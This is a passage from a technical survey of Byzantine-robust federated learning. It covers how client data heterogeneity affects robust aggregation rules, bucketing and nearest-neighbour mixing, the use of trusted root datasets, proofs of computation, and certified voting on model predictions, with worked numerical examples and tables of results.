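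In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues derive heterogeneity from the data instead of assuming fixed values of G and B. Each honest client's data follow its own true regression model, plus noise, and the client draws τ new examples in every round. They show that the differences between honest gradients come from three sources:

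- **Differences between the clients' true models.** These remain throughout training, however much data the clients have.
- **Noise in the labels.** Its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.
- **Random differences between the clients' batches of inputs.** Their effect is large when the current model is far from the clients' true models, and it fades as training brings the model closer. It also shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

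The input batches contribute the B² term, so larger batches can make B as small as necessary. With a suitable robust rule, training then converges despite any Byzantine minority, up to an error that depends on the label noise and the differences between true models. More data does not remove the error caused by those differences, and Byzantine clients increase it.

This is consistent with the breakdown point of Allouah and colleagues because Toso and colleagues make a stronger assumption. In their linear analysis, every honest client's inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The clients' losses therefore have the same curvature, and B would be zero without sampling error. For nonlinear regression, they assume that all honest clients' inputs come from the same distribution, so two hospitals may differ in how patients respond to a treatment but not in the kinds of patients they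 see. The proofs also require new examples in every round, whereas a real client usually trains on the same stored data many times. Toso and colleagues leave fixed datasets to future work, along with clients that take part in only some rounds and attackers that change during training.

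## Robust averaging for clients whose data differ

Robust aggregation needs no copies of the data, but its result is only approximate when honest clients' data differ, and the size of the error depends on the aggregation rule. Several well-known rules that suit workers with similar data do badly when the data differ, so researchers have added steps that bring honest updates closer together before aggregating them.

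### Measuring a rule's error

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare a rule's error with the spread of the honest updates. Let x₁ to xₙ be the updates, S any set of n − f of them, and x̄ the average over S. A rule F is κ-robust against f Byzantine clients if, for all possible updates and every such set S,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where the sum covers S. The set S stands for the honest clients. The server doesn't know who they are, so the inequality must hold for every choice. If the honest updates are identical, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return their common value, just as a majority vote would.

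A smaller κ leads to a better final model. Allouah and colleagues assume that every client computes its gradient over all its data and that the honest clients' average loss is smooth. They prove that the squared gradient of that loss at the final model is at most 4κG², where G is the bound on heterogeneity from the previous section, plus a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. More training shrinks that term but does not reduce 4κG².

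Two common rules show what κ measures. Suppose four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3, and a fifth client is Byzantine. The trimmed mean drops the f smallest and f largest values, here one of each, and averages the other three. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects the single update with the lowest score. In the version that Allouah and colleagues analyse, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f nearest updates, including itself. If the Byzantine client sends −46, the honest updates have scores of 30, 18, 14 and 50, so Krum selects 3.

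| Byzantine client sends | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −46 | −6.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2 | 2 |

The trimmed mean is wrong by 1 in both cases because it drops an honest client's value of 6. Krum is exact against the obvious lie, but a Byzantine client that copies the client whose value is 1 shifts Krum's choice to 2. In that case, the plain average is the most accurate of the three.

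No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f clients send 0 and the other f send 1. The clients that send 0 may all be honest. Their spread is then zero, so the rule must return 0. But the clients that send 1 may instead be honest, with f Byzantine clients among those that send 0. The honest average is then f/(n − f), and the rule still returns 0, with a squared error of exactly f/(n − 2f) times the honest spread. Any κ-robust rule must therefore ignore a group of f clients with unusual data when all the others agree.

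The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit if f is not close to n/2. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not, because their κ stays above a fixed constant even when Byzantine clients are rare. Suppose half the honest clients send 0 and half send 4. One Byzantine client that also sends 4 makes the median 4, however many honest clients there are, while the honest average is 2.

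### Why unusual clients lose out

Robust rules can fail when clients' data differ, even if no client attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on data from 20 honest clients. They made each successive digit rarer than the last and divided the images so that clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4 per cent. They report that models trained with the low-accuracy robust rules had learnt only the two or three most common digits.

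The mimic attack, in which Byzantine clients copy one honest client, makes this neglect worse. In the experiment from the previous section, it reduced Krum's accuracy to 37.3 per cent. Plain averaging still reached 92.7 per cent, because the copies only gave one client extra weight.

Other attacks, such as "a little is enough", hide false updates within the spread of honest ones. The honest reports 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a false report of 1.1 is no further from the average than a typical honest one. If the honest reports were 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1, the attacker would have to send about 2.93 to stay as well hidden. An attacker can therefore introduce a much larger error at the same risk of detection when clients' data differ.

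In a related attack, "Fall of Empires", malicious clients send the average of the honest gradients multiplied by a small negative number. If the honest gradients are scattered on both sides of zero, this false gradient does not stand out. An aggregation rule that selects it, or something near it, moves the model in the wrong direction.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy. The server carries out four steps:

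1. It shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

If four honest clients report 0, 0, 4 and 4 and a Byzantine client also reports 4, the median is 4, but the correct answer is 2, the average of the honest reports. With a bucket size of s = 2, the server shuffles the reports and splits them into two pairs and one single report. It then averages each bucket and takes the median of the three averages, which is 2 in 80 per cent of shuffles and 4 in the other 20 per cent.

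Averaging s updates divides their variance by s, but one Byzantine update contaminates its whole bucket. In the example, the share of false inputs rises from one in five to one in three. The server can therefore use larger buckets only when Byzantine clients are rare. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, if s is chosen to suit the Byzantine share, the expected squared error is at most a constant times the product of f/n and the honest spread. The share of contaminated buckets must stay below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the two medians. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters.

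DETOX's server similarly averages clusters of votes before applying a median. The votes in DETOX come from data with a common distribution, and bucketing extends the idea to clients whose data differ.

The table shows test accuracy on the unequal digit data, with and without buckets of two.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
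| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped every robust rule that had done badly, though Krum remained weak under the mimic attack. The proof, however, holds only on average over random shuffles. In any one round the server may draw a bad shuffle, as in the 20 per cent of cases above, and more accurate gradients from the clients would not prevent this.

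### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replaced the random groups with groups based on distance. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server does the following:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself.
3. It replaces the update with the average of that group.
4. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

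With the reports 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4, each group has four members. Each 0 becomes (0 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2, and each 4 becomes (4 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3. The median falls from 4 to 3, which halves the error. The procedure is deterministic, so these reports always give this result.

Mixing helps more when a smaller share of clients is Byzantine. With five honest clients at 0, five at 4 and one Byzantine client at 4, the mixed values are 2 and 2.4. The median is then wrong by 0.4. Without mixing, it would still be wrong by 2.

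In general, if a rule is κ-robust, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing first gives a combined rule with a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

When Byzantine clients are rare, this is proportional to f/n for any rule whose κ stays bounded, which is the same order as the lower limit. The proof shows that mixing brings the honest updates closer together without moving their average too far.

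The constants matter at realistic attack rates, however. These are the guaranteed values of κ for 100 clients:

| | 1 Byzantine | 10 Byzantine | 20 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Krum after mixing | 0.57 | 6.9 | 18 |

With one Byzantine client, mixing improves Krum's guarantee more than tenfold. It gives no improvement once about 10 per cent or more of the clients are Byzantine, and the trimmed mean alone has a better guarantee throughout. Mixing can even make a particular answer worse. For example, if the reports are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6, where one of the 1s is false and the honest average is 3, mixing moves the median from 2 to 1.75, further from that average.

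The experimental results are more favourable than these bounds. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. They split the digits randomly among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how unequal the clients' data are, and set α to 0.1, which makes the data very unequal. They ran five attacks: "a little is enough", "Fall of Empires", mimic, label flipping and sign flipping, in which attackers reverse their gradients. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98 per cent.

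| Robust rule | Rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing was not the best defence against every attack. Under the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92 per cent alone and 81 per cent with mixing. The advantage of mixing is that none of the five attacks defeated it. The large gain for the trimmed mean is harder to explain because that rule already has a κ of the right order. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analysing average cases instead of worst cases might explain it.

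These accuracies are the highest each model reached in 800 steps, so a server that kept the final model could do worse. Bucketing looks much weaker here than in the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues. One likely reason is that Allouah and colleagues optimised two of the attacks against the defence. Computing all the distances takes time proportional to n², which is manageable for 17 clients but slow for thousands.

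### Momentum and clipping

A client's gradient also changes from round to round because the client samples a different batch each time. Client momentum reduces this noise. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each client sends a running average:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

With β = 0.9, each client's running average covers roughly its last ten gradients. Their sampling errors largely cancel, so honest updates move closer together and malicious ones are harder to disguise. Both teams prove that with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the error from sampling noise disappears as training continues, on average over the random batches. The error from heterogeneity remains, because two hospitals with different patients will still send different running averages. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against the strongest attacks.

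Each client must also keep its running average between rounds. A phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients to average, so momentum suits hospitals and banks better.

Centred clipping limits each client's influence without discarding anyone. The server starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server counts an update in full if it lies within distance τ of the guess v, and shortens any larger deviation to length τ. Suppose v is 2, τ is 4, and the honest clients report 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the Byzantine client copies the 1, every report is within τ of v and the result is the plain average, 2.6. If it sends −46, the server shortens its deviation from −48 to −4 and the result is 2. The honest client at 6 keeps its full influence in both cases, which helps explain why clipping did so well under the mimic attack.

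Choosing τ is difficult. A small value shortens honest updates from unusual clients, while a large one lets every attacker move the result further. The right value depends on the spread of honest updates, which the server doesn't know and which changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that clipping works without bucketing when up to 10 per cent of clients are Byzantine, if τ suits the spread. In their experiments they set τ with a simple formula based on β, and the results led them to recommend clipping in practice. They left open how to adjust τ automatically.

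### The cost of misjudging f

The trimmed mean, Krum and mixing all need a value for f, the number of Byzantine clients, which the server has to estimate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the estimate, f̂, is wrong.

If f̂ is too low, the error can be unlimited. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end still includes a −46 if two clients send it. If f̂ is too high, the rule still works, but its κ cannot be lower than

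f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

This limit exists for the same reason as the earlier one. A rule that tolerates f̂ liars must ignore f̂ clients who disagree with the rest, even if all of them are honest. Krum with mixing provably comes within a constant factor of this limit, although the constant is 84.

The trade-off was tested by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean for averaging. The table compares clients whose data differ greatly (α = 0.1) with clients whose data are fairly similar (α = 10).

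| Estimate f̂ | No attackers, unequal | No attackers, similar | Four attackers, unequal | Four attackers, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers and clients whose data differed, setting the estimated number of attackers, f̂, one too low reduced accuracy from 54.6 per cent to near chance, while setting it one too high reduced accuracy by about five points. A server should therefore err on the high side. This caution lowers accuracy only a little when clients have similar data, but a lot when their data differ. With no attackers, setting f̂ to 7 lowered accuracy by 22 points, because the rule then dropped 14 of the 16 values in every coordinate.

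Systems that select phones at random have this drawback in every round, because they must set f̂ high enough for rounds with unusually many attackers. The attackers in this experiment sent only random noise, so the results do not show how the trade-off changes under a stronger attack.

### What happens when researchers retest published defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that many used easy tests. About 40 per cent relied on simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping, and about half used data distributed similarly across clients. Only 24 per cent tested the cross-device setting. Just 4 per cent reported results for individual clients, although overall accuracy can hide poor results for the unusual clients that a robust rule ignores.

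They then retested the trimmed mean with 20 per cent of clients malicious. The main attack, which they call Stat-Opt, is tailored to the server's aggregation rule and pushes updates in the opposite direction to the honest average. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy by no more than about two percentage points when clients used Federated Averaging. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by as much as 50 points. A defence tested only on MNIST can therefore look strong because the task is easy.

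How researchers simulate heterogeneity also affects the results. Khan and colleagues used a Dirichlet split to divide Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, among clients. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the clients more unequal, reduced accuracy without an attack only from 88 to 86 per cent. Under the Stat-Opt attack, accuracy fell from 80 to 59 per cent. Dyn-Opt, a stronger attack that searches in each round for the largest shift the rule accepts, reduced accuracy to 51 per cent at α = 0.1.

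Another common way to split the data gives each group of clients a larger share of one class. With that split, accuracy under Stat-Opt fell only from 84 to 75 per cent as heterogeneity increased. Clients in the same group have very similar data, so honest updates form tight clusters and false ones are easier to spot.

Defences that look for suspicious clients can also fail. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its history and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It found every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but none on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing.

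One of the retests seems to support using no defence at all. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. The Stat-Opt attack seriously damaged plain averaging when 20 per cent of users were malicious, but did no damage when fewer than 2 per cent were. They argue that it would be impractical for an attacker to control 20 per cent of so many devices.

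The result applies to that attack and does not show that plain averaging is safe. If 2 per cent of clients are attackers, a round of 50 clients still includes one attacker on average, and a single client can control the averaged update by sending an arbitrarily large one. The server would at least need to limit the size of updates.

By the same standards, the evidence for bucketing and mixing is incomplete. The experiments on both methods used strong attacks and data that differed between clients, but they involved 17 to 53 clients and standard image datasets. The results are therefore more relevant to a consortium of hospitals than to a network of phones.

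### Mixing updates that the server cannot see

Nearest-neighbour mixing requires the distances between updates, which a server using ordinary secure aggregation cannot compute. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) describes a protocol that reveals these distances but keeps the updates hidden. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces called shares so that a small group of share holders learns nothing about the number.

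Let z be the largest number of clients that may pool what they know to spy on others. A round has six steps:

1. Each client rounds its gradient to whole numbers and hides it with z random vectors. It sends a different share to every other client. Any z shares reveal nothing about the gradient, and a check catches clients that send inconsistent shares.
2. For every pair of gradients, each client uses its shares to compute a share of the squared distance. The server combines these to recover the distance, correcting up to f false shares.
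3. The server finds the n − f nearest neighbours of each gradient.
4. The clients add a common random vector, unknown to the server, to their shares. The server then retrieves the sum of each group of neighbours with a technique called private information retrieval, which hides from the clients which gradients it is adding. The random vector hides the sum from the server.
5. The server splits each hidden sum into new shares for the clients, who remove the random vector.
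6. The clients help the server compute the distances between these mixtures. The server applies Krum or Multi-Krum, and the clients reveal only the result.

Mixing has a privacy benefit. Krum on its own would reveal one client's gradient to the server, so two earlier private schemes used Multi-Krum instead. After mixing, even the single vector that Krum selects is a combination of n − f gradients.

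The server still learns the distances between all gradients and between all mixtures, and the clients learn which mixtures it selected. The protocol assumes that the server does not collude with any client. It works if n is greater than both 3f and 2(z + f). With 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine, it can protect against up to nine colluding clients. The paper states these guarantees but leaves the proofs to an extended version.

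Egger and Bitar tested this setting with a simple digit classifier on very unequal data. The table shows the highest accuracy from each run, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Fall of Empires | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
| Sign flipping | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
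| Label flipping | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Mixing did clearly better than the Multi-Krum of the earlier private schemes against two attacks, but made very little difference against the other two. Even with mixing, accuracy reached only about 60 per cent on an easy task under "Fall of Empires" and sign flipping.

The main drawback is the amount of communication. For a model with d parameters, each client's traffic grows in proportion to dn², compared with dn for one of the earlier private schemes and d for an ordinary update. Every client must also exchange shares with every other client, which is hard to arrange among phones that may drop out.

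Egger and Bitar reduce communication by having clients send less than a full gradient. The clients agree on a few random directions, and for each direction, a client sends one number that measures how its loss changes when the model moves that way. For the digit classifier, this meant sending 64 numbers instead of 7,840, with similar accuracy. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using five numbers per round. That run had 15 clients, three of them Byzantine, and took 20,000 rounds.

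## Trusted data, proofs of computation and votes on models

Robust averaging relies on comparing clients' updates with one another, so it fails when false updates are as numerous and as plausible as honest ones. *ToFi* (Xia, Tao and Li, 2021) gives a case in which half the clients are honest and the Byzantine half hold the same examples with different labels. Each half's updates fit a consistent dataset, so the server cannot tell which half is lying without other information.

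That information could be a set of examples the server trusts, or proof that each client did its computation correctly. The server can also keep using votes if they are on something other than gradients.

### Scoring updates against trusted examples

*FLTrust* (2020) describes a server with a small root dataset that its operator has collected and checked. Around 100 examples may be enough, so the operator can pay people to label them. For next-word prediction, Google had its own employees type on Gboard. In each round, the server does the following:

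1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would, to get its own update g₀.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between g₀ and each client's update gᵢ. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It changes negative values to zero. The result is the client's trust score, TSᵢ.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
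5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The combined update is therefore

g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Suppose a model has two parameters, the server's own update is (1, 0), and five clients report.

| Client | Update sent | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
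| Honest, unusual data | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Byzantine | (−100, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Byzantine | (600, 800) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The result is about (0.75, 0.22). Neither attacker gains anything by sending a long vector. The attacker that opposes the server has no influence, but neither does the honest client with unusual data. The average of the three honest clients' rescaled updates is (0.33, 0.27), so the server moves the model much further in its own direction than those clients would.

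FLTrust does not need an honest majority. Every update with a nonzero weight is as long as g₀ and less than 90 degrees from it, so their average is also less than 90 degrees from g₀ and no longer than it, however many clients are Byzantine. With fewer than 100 root examples and 40 to 60 per cent of clients malicious, *FLTrust* reports models as accurate as those from Federated Averaging without an attack. The attackers in those tests adapted their attacks to the defence.

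The lower bounds described earlier do not rule this out. They show that no defence works once half the clients are Byzantine, but they apply only to servers that have nothing except the clients' reports.

The paper also proves that the final model stays within a limited distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and, more importantly, that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. The main error term grows roughly with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| the number of root examples. The bound holds even if every client is malicious, so one cannot conclude from it that the honest clients' data improve on what the server could learn from the root dataset alone.

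### Correcting updates instead of rejecting them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that FLTrust discards honest clients whose data differ from the root dataset. Their method, BR-DRAG, also rescales each update to the length of g₀, but then pulls it towards g₀ instead of weighting it:

vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ + λᵢ · g₀, where λᵢ = c · (1 − cosine similarity)

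The server averages the corrected updates with equal weights. Xiao and colleagues set c to 0.5 in their experiments with attacks, so an update that points in the same direction as g₀ stays unchanged and one that points in the opposite direction becomes g₀.

In the example, the honest client with unusual data now contributes (0.68, 0.16). The attacker that sent (−100, 0) contributes (1, 0), and the overall result is (0.80, 0.16). With c = 0.5, every corrected update moves the model at least half as far in the server's direction as g₀ would, whatever the client sent. An attacker can still push the model at right angles to that direction, by up to about 0.65 times the length of g₀.

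Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients, ten of which took part in each round. When 30 per cent of the clients were Byzantine and reversed their updates, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.4 and 9.8 per cent higher than FLTrust's in two tests. It still converged when 60 per cent were Byzantine, while two methods based on the geometric median degraded severely.

The comparison with FLTrust is less clear than it looks because the formula Xiao and colleagues give for FLTrust swaps the roles of client and server. The published rule uses the client's direction and the server's length. In a separate test, they put trust scores into BR-DRAG with the correct direction and length, and their own correction still did better. But the trust-score version did not divide by the sum of the scores, so it took shorter steps than FLTrust would.

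The root dataset was also much larger, with 3,000 examples by default. If 40 clients share CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each has 1,250 on average, so the server held more than twice as much data as a typical client. The comparisons do not include a model trained on the root dataset alone, which would have shown how much the clients added.

### When the trusted sample does not represent the clients

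When the model has only one parameter, FLTrust rescales every update it accepts to g₀, so the model learns only from the root dataset. In the earlier example, three clients held the value 3 and two held 13. A server whose root dataset contains only 3s would train the model to 3, although the clients' average is 7. In larger models, clients' updates can add directions that g₀ lacks, but FLTrust still uses the root dataset to select which clients' updates to accept.

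Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with poor root datasets. Its accuracy fell when they reduced the number of examples, corrupted between 2.5 and 10 per cent of them, or removed three classes. Even with those classes missing, BR-DRAG did better than their version of FLTrust did with a complete root dataset. The text gives the dataset for these tests as CIFAR-100, but the figure caption gives CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether the three missing classes were 3 or 30 per cent of the total.

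In a more realistic test, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (*Bant*, 2026) trained a network to detect heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each with between 10,000 and 20,000 records. The trusted data were 100 recordings from PTB-XL, a public dataset collected elsewhere.

The Bant method scores clients by how much their gradients lower the loss on the trusted examples, rather than by the gradients' direction. The server tries a step with each client's gradient separately, weights clients in proportion to the reduction, and ignores any gradient that raises the loss. Part of each weight carries over from earlier rounds, so an honest client doesn't lose all its influence after one unlucky batch.

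The table shows the results for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The measure is the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that gives every patient the same diagnosis.

| Method | No attack | Label flipping, 3 of 5 Byzantine | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Fall of Empires, 4 of 5 | A little is enough, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
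| Adam, no defence | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| FLTrust | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Bant | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Bant's F1 score fell from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68 with four Byzantine hospitals, although its other results look almost unaffected. The F1 score also drops when more of the positive diagnoses are false alarms.

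Molodtsov and colleagues say FLTrust failed because it needs an honest majority. That is doubtful, because FLTrust's rule needs no majority and its worst result came when only two of the five hospitals were Byzantine. The test with four Byzantine hospitals is more informative, because the false updates point exactly opposite to the one honest hospital's and FLTrust must reject one or the other. If the researchers used the published rule, FLTrust accepted the false updates only in rounds when the honest update pointed away from the server's own, and such rounds must have been common. The 100 outside recordings did contain useful information, since Bant succeeded with them, but a single update computed from so few was probably too noisy to judge the direction of other updates.

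Xia and colleagues also use the loss on trusted examples. In the simplest version of their method, the server looks for the weighted average of the clients' models with the lowest loss on a reference dataset of 100 to 500 examples. The result is always at least as good on those examples as the plain average of the honest models, because that average is one of the options. This guarantee does not cover data missing from the reference set. Xia and colleagues consider this version too slow and too dependent on the reference data, so their practical algorithm gives larger weights to models with lower losses and adds two filters to remove outliers.

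They assume that the reference examples follow the distribution of all the clients' combined data. Molodtsov and colleagues call the requirement for a representative server sample unrealistic, and assume instead that honest clients' gradients are similar. Their guarantee needs only one honest client, but a larger trusted sample reduces only part of its error. The part caused by differences between clients remains.

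For hospitals, the problem is worst with rare diseases, where federated learning has the most to offer. If the root dataset contains no cases of a rare disease, the server has no basis for trusting an update from the one hospital that treats it. Someone would have to share such cases with the server, and Li and colleagues note that privacy concerns can make trusted data unavailable.

Clean examples are also a poor test for hidden behaviour, such as classifying any marked car as a bird. The server must inspect each update to score it, so these methods do not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

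### Proving that a client did the computation

A server that cannot repeat a client's work could ask the client to prove that it did the work correctly. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For federated training, the procedure could be:

1. Before training, the client publishes a commitment to its dataset, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them.
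2. In each round, the server sends the model and a random seed that determines which examples the client must use.
3. The client computes its update, along with a proof that the agreed program produces this update from the model, the seed and the committed data.
4. The server checks the proof and rejects the update if the check fails.

One honest computation is then enough, and the server doesn't have to compare clients. A client can no longer send an arbitrary vector or change its data from round to round to suit an attack.

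Hardware attestation provides similar evidence if the server trusts the maker of the client's processor. The client runs the training program in a protected part of the chip. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it, together with the program's output, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The server can check the signature to verify which program produced the update. To show which data the program used, the program must also check the data against the client's commitment. Attestation fails if an attacker extracts the key or interferes with the protected part of the chip.

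As with copied batches, neither method shows that the data are true. The client that replaced 3 with 51 could still prove its gradient correct. The server could also require proof that the data pass simple checks. When w is 5, requiring every example to lie between 0 and 10 would keep every reported gradient between −5 and 5, but a false value of 10 would still pass.

The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the computation needed to produce them. Arun and colleagues gave 10,000-fold as the minimum overhead, at which a phone that trains for ten seconds would need more than a day to produce the proof. Attestation avoids most of this work, but every client must have a suitable processor, which is easier to arrange among ten hospitals than among millions of phones.

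### Voting on predictions

Cao, Jia and Gong return to majority voting in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), but apply it to the predictions of trained models. The server picks many random subsets of k clients and trains a separate model with each subset. To classify a new input, it runs every model on it and returns the most common label.

This vote can work when the training data differ between models, because models with different parameters often give the same answer. Suppose each model labels a number "high" if it exceeds a threshold. Three honest models have learned thresholds of 4.1, 4.7 and 5.2, and two corrupted models have a threshold of 100. A vote on the thresholds would select 100, since only the corrupted models share a value. But if the input is 9, all three honest models output "high", and a vote on the labels selects that answer by three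 to two.

However, the vote is correct only if the honest models favour the right answer by a large enough margin to outvote the corrupted ones. If the input is 4.9, the honest model with a threshold of 5.2 and the two corrupted models all predict "low", so the majority vote is wrong. Still, the correct label for a picture, unlike the sign of a gradient, is the same whichever client's data the model learns from.

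Cao and colleagues calculate how large the lead must be. If f of the n clients are malicious, the share of subsets that contain none of them is

C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and subsets of ten, this is about 82 per cent. The other 18 per cent of models may be completely under the attackers' control. In the worst case, all of those models would have voted for the leading label and now vote for the runner-up. The result is safe if, without an attack, the leader's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than

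2 · (1 − C(n − f, k)/C(n, k))

which here is about 37 percentage points. If 90 per cent of the models say "seven" and 6 per cent say "one", the lead is 84 points and the prediction is safe against up to 52 malicious clients.

The guarantee holds whether those clients send false updates, falsify their data or do both, so it also covers the data poisoning that a vote on gradients or a proof of computation would miss.

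There are far too many possible subsets to train a model for each, so Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on handwritten digits and used a statistical bound to account for the rest. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given number of malicious clients. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, it was 88 per cent. A single model trained by Federated Averaging was more accurate without attackers, but its certified accuracy fell to zero with one malicious client.

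The clients in these tests already held unequal data. Cao and colleagues divided them into ten groups, one for each digit, and sent half of each digit's images to that digit's group. When they raised this share to 90 per cent, certified accuracy fell but was still 83 per cent with ten malicious clients. At 90 per cent, about 35 per cent of random subsets contain no client from a given digit's group, so many of the models are trained on few examples of that digit. The majority vote can still be right if enough of the other models have learned the digit.

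Cao and colleagues also tested the method on activity data from the smartphones of 30 people, which differed naturally between clients. Subsets of two clients give only 435 possible models, so they trained them all and needed no statistical estimate. Certified accuracy fell to zero at nine malicious clients.

### What the vote on predictions costs

Larger subsets produce better models but are more likely to include an attacker. Even if all the honest models always agreed, 1,000 clients in subsets of ten could withstand at most 66 malicious clients, because beyond that fewer than half the subsets are free of attackers. With 500 models, the statistical margin lowers this limit to 60, and certified accuracy in the experiment reached zero at 61. The limit would be 13 with subsets of 50 and 499 with subsets of one, but in the latter case each model would learn from a single client.

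Each of the 500 models is trained by only ten clients, so an average client helps to train only five. The server, however, has to store all 500 and run each one for every prediction. If each model had a billion parameters at four bytes each, storing them would take two terabytes. The ten clients in a subset also have to stay available throughout training, which lasted 3,000 rounds for the digits, so phones that take part only once cannot be used.

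*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea by dividing the clients into groups and training one model per group. If the groups do not overlap, 20 malicious clients can corrupt at most 20 models. With 100 groups of ten, that is 20 per cent of the votes, close to the 18 per cent for random subsets, but each client trains only one model. Votes are compared between groups, rather than within them as in DETOX, so clients can keep their data to themselves.

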